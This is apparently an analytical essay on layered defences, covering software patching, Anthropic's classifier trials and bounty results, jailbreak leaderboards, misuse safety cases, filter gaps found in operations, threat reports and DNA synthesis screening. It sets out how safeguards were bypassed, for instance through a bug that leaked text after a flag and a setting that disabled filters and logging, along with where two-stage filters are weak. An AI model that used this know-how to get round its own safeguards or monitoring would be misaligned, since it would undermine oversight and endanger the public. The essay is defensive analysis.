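Attackers seem to use only a small share of the flaws available to them. Grossman says about 1 per cent of known flaws have ever been exploited, but gives no source. If that is roughly right, a company with 1,000 known flaws has about ten that attackers have ever used. Fixing 100 at random would probably remove one of the ten. A company that knew which ten they were could remove all ten with a tenth of the work.

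The other 990 flaws may still be dangerous, because some attackers would move to the next-easiest flaw if those ten were no longer available. Grossman hints at this by observing that nothing has forced attackers to innovate.

Attackers have the most success with a software flaw in the first two years after it becomes public, according to findings quoted in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024). The flaw then becomes less useful to them as people patch or replace their systems. A patch therefore does the most good if people install it early, and a company with a long backlog may do better to start with recent flaws than with the oldest.

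Even prompt patching comes too late to stop some attacks. According to the title of Schneier's post, attackers began using most of that year's top flaws before a patch was available. Patches could protect people from later attacks, but defenders had to rely on other layers, such as sandboxes and monitoring, against the first ones.

### Discovery by AI

Most of this evidence comes from a time when finding flaws took skilled people a lot of work. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that AI has overturned old assumptions about how many flaws there are to find, much as better automated testing tools did before it. AI can also produce working exploits. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, gives no figures for how many flaws AI tools have found or how many of those flaws developers have confirmed and fixed, so we can't judge from the essay how large the problem is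 for software maintainers.

Maintainers have to check each report, write a fix and get it to users. Gaynor says that when maintainers receive reports faster than they can handle them, they end up fixing a random sample and hoping that attackers don't use the rest. In the earlier example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, patching was fast enough but discovery was too slow, so finding more flaws would help the defender. But if a team already has more reports than it can handle, finding more flaws only lengthens the queue.

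Gaynor proposes removing whole classes of flaw at once. In one old program of a few hundred thousand lines, every database query was unsafe. The team wrote a single safe function for running queries, moved every query to it and banned any other method, rather than reviewing the queries one by one. This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept developers from reintroducing them.

Such a project can shrink the backlog even for an overwhelmed team that may feel it has no time for one. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month and can fix 20. If it fixes them one at a time, 160 are waiting after two months and 480 after six. If it instead spends the first two months on a change that removes nine-tenths of all flaws, old and new, the queue reaches 200 and then drops to 20. Only ten new reports then arrive each month, so the team clears the queue by the end of the fourth month. However,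 up to 40 more flaws stay open during the first two months than if the team had fixed them one at a time.

Developers cannot remove every class of flaw in this way. But using 2025 data on the most common causes of flaws known to have been exploited, Gaynor judged that they could remove six of the top ten, including all of the top three. Removing a whole class closes many routes of attack at once, so it can help even where flaws are dense and single repairs achieve almost nothing.

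AI could also change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that when a search tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. If similar AI tools raised the chance of rediscovery from 10 to 80 per cent, publishing a flaw would be better under Rescorla's formula whenever the secret harm was more than a quarter of the public harm, rather than more than nine times the public harm. A flaw that a common tool finds easily would then be among the first to fix, because attackers would probably find it soon.

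Faster exploit writing has the opposite effect in the formula because it increases the public harm. Rescorla mentions persistent rumours that attackers study patches to identify the flaws being repaired. BUSBY needed a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into an exploit. If AI reduced that to one day, attackers would have three more weeks to use the exploit against people who hadn't updated. Users would then have to install patches much faster to get the same protection.

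## Controlled tests of AI misuse safeguards

An AI developer can test a safeguard by switching it off and sending the same requests again. The same comparison isn't possible for a software patch, because nobody can rerun the past year without it. AI developers can also pay people to attack the whole system, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. Most of the detailed results come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

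### The 2025 trials

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model with one filter on its input and another on its output. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both filters on examples that a model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got the model to answer all ten questions, but nine described methods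 that got it to answer more than six.

The filters also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. The trial showed that filters could withstand a long attack, but not that they could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues then sent a random tenth of the trial's prompts to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

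| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks that the new layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 13% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 75% |

Only 16 per cent of attacks succeeded even without safeguards, probably because people had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer useful. The input filter lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points and the output filter by only 1.5, but the output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that reached it. As in the models of layers, its effect on the overall rate looks small because earlier layers had already caught most attacks.

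The table doesn't show how the output filter would have performed alone, so we can't tell how often the two filters miss the same requests. Its figures also come from replaying prompts that people wrote against the full system. Someone who faced only the input filter could have concentrated on beating it, and would probably have succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time.

A later version needed much less computing power and refused far fewer legitimate requests. In an automated test with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Software had assembled the attacks from known and new techniques, so the result doesn't show how well the later version would withstand people who adapted to it.

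Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which more people tested another early version of the filters. On the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the filters, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. A method that worked on seven questions didn't automatically work on the last, which took each of them at least three more hours. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer legitimate requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

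### What the 2026 versions add

Further testing of the two-filter system showed that a request or an answer could look harmless to a filter that saw only one of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. They then made two versions that needed less computation and paid people to attack all of them. In the table, a break is an attack method that got the system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

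| System | Breaks | Queries by testers | Breaks per million queries | Relative running cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

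The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The biggest measured change is that the last system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single filter. It also refuses only one ordinary request in 2,000. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. If the first and last systems were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, and chance would produce a gap that large about 5 per cent of the time.

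The tests also differed in which models the systems guarded. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. The samples and marking schemes should have made those two systems easier to break, so they can't explain the lower rates.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. So even when nobody finds such a method in a bounty, one may still exist.

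The move from two filters to one also shows that removing a layer can make a system stronger. Each of the old filters had a gap that the other didn't reliably cover, and the new filter had access to the information that both had used.

An attack can succeed against the two-stage systems by getting past only one stage. In the third system, the strong filter checks only what the cheap one flags, so any attack the cheap filter misses gets through. If the cheap filter missed 2 per cent of attacks and the strong one missed 10 per cent of those it checked, the system would let through 11.8 per cent of attacks. Two independent layers with the same miss rates would let through 0.2 per cent.

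The layers, however, would refuse everything either filter flagged. In the third system, the lightweight first filter flagged about 10 per cent of all traffic, nearly all of it presumably innocent. Passing those conversations to a second filter keeps refusals low, but this works only if the first filter misses very few attacks. Anthropic therefore set that filter to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data.

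### Filters that miss different things

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether different filters make the same mistakes, using about 7,000 conversations with attackers whose work they had not used for training. They compared a small filter, an even smaller one and the probe, each set to refuse 0.1 per cent of a sample of ordinary conversations.

Combining the scores of the two filters reduced successful attacks only modestly, while combining the small filter with the probe reduced them substantially, even though the probe uses far less compute than a second filter. The two filters' scores were also more closely correlated than those of the small filter and the probe. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the probe's advantage probably comes from examining the model's internal state instead of its text. This supports Eslamimehr's recommendation that layers should examine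 different kinds of input.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each pair on the same conversations they had used to choose its best weighting. This overstates how well the combinations work, though equal weights did almost as well for the filter and the probe. They also measured how similarly the filters ranked conversations, not how often both missed the same attack. We therefore can't use their measure in the formula for two layers' joint miss rate, whereas we could use Yang's count of attacks that got past two AI judges.

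### Repairs after a break

A developer can also strengthen a filter after an attack gets past it. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first trial by date into two halves. A model wrote variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained the filter on these variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent.

Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. The repair raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in a set on advanced biology from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The later attacks came from the same trial as the earlier ones, and probably often from the same people. Repairs would do less against a new kind of attack.

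Fixing jailbreaks quickly works best against attackers who need help over a long period. In 2025, Anthropic expected a good public jailbreak for these subjects to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The tests don't confirm that forecast, but if it is right, someone who needed advice on each of 60 days could get it on at most 12 of them, unless they had a private method. Quick fixes would barely hinder someone who could save up their questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak was available.

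### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards from several companies and measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but adds that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

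Davies says that, within the same period, the latest models from some companies also took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. The subject of the request made an even larger difference, since his team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, with general capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. This suggests that the gains came from work on the safeguards.

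The person who discovers a universal jailbreak spends the seven hours, but anyone they share it with can use it at once, so a 40-fold increase in expert time doesn't mean a 40-fold reduction in misuse. The increase protects against people who would have to find a jailbreak themselves. It protects against others only as long as nobody shares one or the developer quickly fixes any that are shared.

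These figures are from 2025 and don't cover newer models. They also compare only particular pairs of models, so they don't show that expert time grows 40-fold with every generation.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested flagship models from four companies against the same set of attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that attackers can combine in hundreds of millions of ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

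The researchers tested each combination on up to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects. To save money, they started with eight requests per subject and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than half. They tried the rest on 24 more per subject. If a combination again worked on at least half, they tested it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one subject.

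The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks from each search and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Found among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost: chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
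| Cost: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost: cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For chemical weapons, the cost gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, tries combinations one at a time, runs a cheap test on each and confirms only the promising ones. Running the full confirmation test on every combination would raise the chemical figure for Grok from $102 to $719. Timm and colleagues also divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These averages are lower partly because they count many near-duplicates, while an attacker may need only one method.

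Where the search found no working combination, the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker should expect to spend. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, for example, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and that limit on the success rate gives the minimum expected cost. The bound is the same in all twelve cases, so it can't show whether a model would cost $15,000 or $15 million to break.

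It also applies only to fixed attacks of this kind. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's answers, which might take fewer resources.

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini, the weaker models, but the share stayed at zero on the other two. Timm and colleagues attribute their results to more than a year of work on several layers. The test can't show which safeguard made the two stronger models more resistant, because it treated each system as a whole, as an outside attacker would.

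The automatic grading probably understates the number of successes. In a check against 600 answers graded by people, it missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2 per cent of the failures as successes. That error is far too small to explain the gap between companies.

Grok is also a clear example of partial mitigation. The expert's choices included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four subjects. The change obstructs someone who specifically wants a biological weapon, but anyone willing to settle for a chemical one can still get help from Grok 4.5 for about $100.

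### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the number of attacks a safeguard prevents, which figures in hours and dollars don't measure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company and novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

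The company first gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets answered over time. It keeps the testers' accounts open throughout, because closing them would interrupt the experiment. A second group measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the company adds that time to a tester's total whenever the tester would have lost an account.

The uplift model then converts the delay into a change in the chance of success:

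p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker needs answered and Q is the number of answers he can use per day, so r/Q is the time he would need without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time he spends getting those requests past the safeguards. Suppose he needs 90 answers and can use three a day, which would take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, after 90 days he has the same chance of success as he would have had after 30 days without them.

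The expected harm is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage from each success and by the average chance of success, given how long attackers persist. The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The formula printed for the no-assistant case uses the unguarded curve, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, of which 90 last three months and 10 last a year, and safeguards triple the time needed. A three-month attempt then makes as much progress as it would in one month without safeguards, and a year-long attempt makes as much as it would in four. The chances of success below are invented.

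| What attackers can use | Three-month attempts | Year-long attempts | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 8% | 2.6 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 3% | 0.48 |

The unguarded assistant adds 2.41 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.29, so the safeguards prevent 2.12. They work mainly by making attackers give up. The three-month attempts account for 1.8 of the 2.6 successes without safeguards but only 0.18 of the 0.48 with them.

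This result assumes that attackers keep using the same assistant. In the safety case, they make the same requests in the same order but take longer. Suppose they could instead switch to a rival model that gives a 1 per cent chance of success after three months and 4 per cent after a year. That would produce 1.3 successes a year, so the safeguards would prevent 1.3 successes a year instead of 2.12. If the company also uses the rival model as its baseline, its guarded assistant seems to add no risk, even though the rival's availability means that the safeguards prevent fewer successful attacks.

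The company also has to show that its assistant can raise the risk only through the type of attack it tested, and that nobody will remove the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Clymer and colleagues rest both claims largely on expert judgement, so even careful measurement of the filters can't make up for a mistake about either.

The model can also underestimate the effect of safeguards. It holds the number of attempts fixed, so it doesn't count people who never try because they expect the assistant to refuse.

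Clymer and colleagues use their model to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit, because novices need time to make progress. The hypothetical company promises to correct such a problem within one month, which leaves two months to spare. The inputs are examples, and a threat that needs only a few days of help would leave no such margin.

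### Testers and attackers

Paid testers have some advantages over real attackers. In Anthropic's trials, they learned which answers had passed, whereas a novice might lose weeks to a plausible but wrong answer before noticing the error. Getting past the filters can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion methods on a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on it.

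In other ways the tests are not demanding enough. Testers could claim a reward once an answer had half the detail of one given without safeguards, and many then moved on to the next question, though a determined attacker would want the rest. Testers also can't break the law to evade account bans, so the safety case relies on experts to estimate how much easier evasion would be for attackers who do.

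A test of a filter can also miss routes that avoid it. One report in the first trial seemed to show answers to every question, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error that kept sending text briefly after the output filter had flagged the response. They found the error because a tester happened to use it. No tester would have found the contractor traffic that bypassed Anthropic's filters, because the bounty programme gave no access to it.

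Whether a higher cost deters attackers depends on how much they can pay. In May 2025, Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak was $26,000, which it equated to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. At that rate, the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours raises the price of a jailbreak from about $90 to $3,640. The novices considered in the safety case have up to $30,000, so they could still afford that if they found a willing expert. They might just be able to match the $26,000 reward, but not the $35,000 maximum that Anthropic offered to testers of its last two systems. None of these sums would stop a state-backed group, which could employ its own experts.

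## Operating records of AI services and DNA synthesis screening

A developer that knows people can get past its filters has to judge how often this will happen and which other routes attackers might take. In February 2026, Anthropic published its judgements on chemical and biological weapons in its first risk report. These judgements concern individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic lists eight ways such people could get sustained help from its models, but has redacted the seventh. The table gives the rest.

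| Route | Main controls | Evidence offered | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreak | Filters, bounty, web searches, repairs | None known since May 2025 | Rare |
| Private jailbreak the attacker finds | Filters, bounty, repairs | Testers found few, and most seemed to make answers worse | Plausible, but less likely than the first route |
| Private jailbreak the attacker buys | The same, plus searches of black markets | Searches found none | Unlikely |
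| Abused exemption from the filters | Vetting, monitoring of use, searches for leaked access keys | A description of the process | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Stolen weights, used privately | Protection of the weights | A description of the controls | Very challenging for most attackers |
| Stolen weights, spread to others | The same, plus shutting down copies | An argument from the steps required | Unlikely |
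| Harmless-looking questions | Filters designed to limit this | The design of the filters | Unlikely |

Only the first three rows are based on a search for successful attacks. For the other four, the company describes its controls and explains why it expects them to work.

All the judgements are based on the assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It still expects the filters to reduce risk in that case, but is less confident.

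Anthropic also leaves its weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4, without these filters, which it applies to Claude Opus 4 and stronger models. In a trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, those who also had an unguarded Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with an unguarded Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Someone blocked on a strong model can therefore switch to a weaker one, but gets less help from it.

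### Jailbreaks and repairs

Anthropic gives most attention to public jailbreaks, meaning those that an ordinary internet search would find. It does so because refusal training alone is a weak barrier, and many published methods get round it on most companies' models. As of February 2026, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak that had got past its filters since it introduced them in May 2025. This is better than its forecast that one might be available on up to 10–20% of days.

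Contractors who search closed forums found no private jailbreaks, but Anthropic says it can't tell whether none existed or the contractors failed to get into the right places. Its own testers and outside experts did find some. More than 100 people a month took part in the bounty programme, and the company had fixed every jailbreak they and the outside experts reported except the most recent.

Those repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company aimed to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of a discovery. It has not published how long the repairs took, so we can't tell how long each method stayed usable. A slow repair does little harm if only the tester knows the method, but the company can't be sure that nobody else has found it.

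Anthropic also says that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a reported jailbreak may also stop unreported ones. Suppose ten private methods exist, and eight of them depend on the same weakness as a reported one. If the fix removes that weakness, an attacker who knows one of the ten has an 80 per cent chance of losing it, while an attacker who knows all ten still has two that work.

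Such a repair would be much more useful than the typical software patch, which rarely removes a flaw that a particular attacker knows about. It works like Gaynor's removal of a whole class of flaws. But Anthropic doesn't say how many jailbreaks share a weakness, and the benefit depends on whether the repair removes that weakness or only trains the filter to recognise the reported attack.

The bounty programme may also be a poor guide to how many private jailbreaks exist. Zvi noted from the August 2026 risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute had been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what attackers could find. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the institute developed a new attack technique in February 2026, soon after Anthropic reported a long test in which nobody found a universal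 jailbreak. So a capable outsider can find methods that more than 100 bounty hunters miss.

Anyone who buys a jailbreak could report it to Anthropic for the bounty, and Anthropic would then fix the flaw, so the method would stop working for the seller and the other buyers. If each buyer has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the method has an 80 per cent chance of staying secret with one buyer but only an 11 per cent chance with ten. Anthropic reasons that a seller would therefore need a small, trusted group of customers, which is unlikely to include a would-be terrorist. The argument is weaker if the seller sells only once, at a high price.

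The decision to de-emphasise offline monitoring makes both kinds of private jailbreak harder to detect. Someone with a private jailbreak has already got past the live filters, and offline monitoring, which Anthropic called an important backstop in 2025, was one of the few ways to notice them. With less monitoring, the company has less reason to infer from its records that private jailbreaks are rare.

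### Exemptions, weights and ordinary-looking questions

One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other people also have them. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to the individual employees who need them within large organisations, instead of to the whole organisation.

That change matters because any exempted user could misuse the access or have it stolen. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 per user per year, and users are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 10 per cent with 10,000 users and about 1 per cent with 1,000. These figures are invented, and the risks may not be independent, since a single break-in at the customer could expose many users at once. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions and says its vetting will have to improve as it does.

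A separate product for the US government also runs without the filters. Its users must work on isolated government networks and hold a security clearance, which millions of people do. In its risk report, Anthropic lists continuing checks on trusted customers' use as a control on exemptions, but it states in an appendix that it doesn't currently monitor use of the government product. It relies instead on the government's vetting and the isolation of the networks.

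A second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved devices can connect, and limits on outgoing data would make it slow to copy several terabytes. Zvi points out that Anthropic was still excluding state-backed attackers from its security claims in August, when it had much stronger models to protect.

Anthropic treats private use of stolen weights and their wider release as separate routes because, if one skilled thief released the weights, other people could download what they would have found almost impossible to steal. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice such a release and act to shut it down. This control is weaker than it looks because people who had already copied the weights could keep using them.

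On harmless-looking questions, Anthropic reports only that it designed its filters with them in mind. Yet this is the route most like the biological cases it has since reported. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that users don't announce that they want to build a weapon, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). The same questions can come from someone developing a vaccine. The reported cases involved working scientists, though, not the novices considered in the February list.

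### The route that was not on the list

The February list does not include the contractors' platforms, where the filters were off for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, five times the number allowed under the largest customer's exemptions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left the vetting of these people to outside vendors, and many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less capable attackers the company worries about.

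A setting meant for internal traffic had switched off both the filters and the logging. Eslamimehr's formula describes this kind of shared weakness, since one mistake disabled two controls that would otherwise have backed each other up. Restoring offline monitoring to its former priority would not have helped, because the traffic never reached any review system.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the raw transcripts of all 133 million exchanges. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from people testing the models. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

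The search is evidence against serious misuse but can't rule it out, because staff read only transcripts that the model had flagged. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that others exist. The company's regular tests compared the filters across the services on its list, so they could not reveal a service missing from the list.

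In a second incident, detection took much longer than response. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. Halving the response time would have shortened the access by at most 45 minutes, while halving the detection time would have shortened it by at least a week.

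The meaning of the company's ratings has also changed. In February it judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. By August it thought its models might significantly help relevant groups, but it had raised the threshold for stronger action from significant help to the ability to substitute for scarce human experts. A security gap is more serious when the model is more capable, so a judgement about a route can go out of date even if the route hasn't changed.

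Outsiders have checked little of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February risk report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that part. METR's finding doesn't apply to biological misuse, but it shows that an outside reader can disagree with the company's reasoning even when given non-public material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review of the risk reports but, according to The Next Web, had not ordered one for the August edition.

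### Threat reports

AI companies also publish accounts of misuse they have detected. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report collected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, five of which concerned biology (Anthropic, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that in one 30-day period the company found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern, but could not establish whether anyone intended harm.

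Some of these users tried another route after Anthropic blocked the first. In May 2026, someone affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to help write a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the user turned to less restricted models when Claude refused. Scripps News also reports that users in the five cases got around regional restrictions.

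Anthropic responded to such cases by banning accounts and blocking the networks they used. It also restricted some suspicious accounts to older models, including Sonnet 4. A banned user may open a new account or move to a competitor, where Anthropic can't monitor them, whereas a user limited to an older model gets less help and may stay on Anthropic's service. Restricting accounts this way deliberately uses displacement, and it makes sense only if Anthropic is right that the older model can't do much harm.

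Other companies describe similar behaviour. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said that the people behind Stop News, a Russian influence operation it had disrupted a year earlier, had returned and were using ChatGPT to write instructions for videos that they apparently made with other companies' tools. According to Capital FM, Google reported in September 2026 that someone had tried to get a full guide to making biological weapons from its Gemini model.

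These cases show that some blocked users come back or switch to a competitor, but not what share do. To measure that, a company would have to recognise the same person behind a new account, and it usually can't track people who move to a competitor. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans. Those figures give some idea of how often it admits a mistake, but they don't measure how many banned users opened another account without appealing.

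We know even less about users whom the companies never caught. Anthropic's 35 cases imply a total of about 39 if it detects nine in ten of the efforts it would want to know about, and 350 if it detects one in ten. A fall in reported cases could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are avoiding detection.

Companies could narrow that range by searching the same traffic with two independent methods. Suppose the first finds 35 efforts, the second finds 20, and ten appear in both searches. The first method found half of the second's 20, which suggests that its 35 are about half of all efforts, so the total would be about 70. The true number would probably be higher, because both methods are likely to miss the most careful users.

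Only one misuse case in the September threat report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. This may be because these newer models have stricter filters, but they also have fewer users and were available for only part of the period. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, and Anthropic later retrained the biological filter on Fable 5 to block fewer of them.

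### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets advice from an AI model still has to make a working biological agent. For some agents this requires made-to-order DNA, which companies sell to laboratories. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. If an order matches, staff ask why the customer needs the DNA and can refuse to supply it.

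Like other controls outside the model, screening works regardless of where the customer got the advice, provided the plan requires synthetic DNA. It does nothing about chemical weapons or biological agents obtained in other ways. Anthropic (2026), in its June 2026 policy framework, called for both duties on AI developers and public investment to make biological attacks harder to carry out.

Screening does not cover all DNA synthesis. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen orders and customers. The group has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make synthetic genes. But an attacker needs only one supplier willing to fill the order, so the share of capacity is a poor measure of how hard it is to find one. Some laboratories can also make their own DNA on desktop machines.

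Governments have relied mostly on voluntary rules and funding conditions. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but none had appeared by the deadline. When Anthropic published its biological cases in September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026) that they showed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research.

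The British government's October 2024 guidance sets out how suppliers should screen but doesn't require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for suppliers in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes binding.

A condition on funding affects suppliers indirectly, through their customers. The researchers it covers are mostly not the people likely to misuse DNA, but they are valuable customers, so a supplier that wants their business has a reason to screen all its orders. The effect is weak on suppliers that sell mainly to private companies or abroad. A duty on suppliers covers every order they receive, although it too applies only within the country.

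### The 2025 patch

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested whether screening software could detect DNA encoding AI-altered versions of proteins of concern (*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, *Science*, October 2025). They used AI design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 such proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools.

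The tools recognised the natural proteins well but detected the altered ones unreliably, and some tools did much worse than others. The researchers worked with the tools' developers on a patch, after which the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

The researchers ran all the tests on computers, without making the proteins. They had to predict which versions would work, and the 97 per cent figure is only as reliable as those predictions. It also applies only to AI-altered proteins of the kinds they tested, so it doesn't measure the share of all dangerous orders that suppliers would stop.

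Before publishing, the team told suppliers and officials, waited for the patch and put the sensitive data under controlled access. The researchers Rescorla had in mind announced software flaws before many users had installed a patch. The team's approach reduced the public harm from disclosure, though suppliers who had not updated their software stayed exposed.

### What the patch is worth while some suppliers don't screen

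The patch makes no difference to an attacker who can find a supplier that doesn't screen. That attacker doesn't need AI to alter a protein, since the supplier wouldn't check for the natural version. The patch is useful against an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen, or who can't buy from those that don't.

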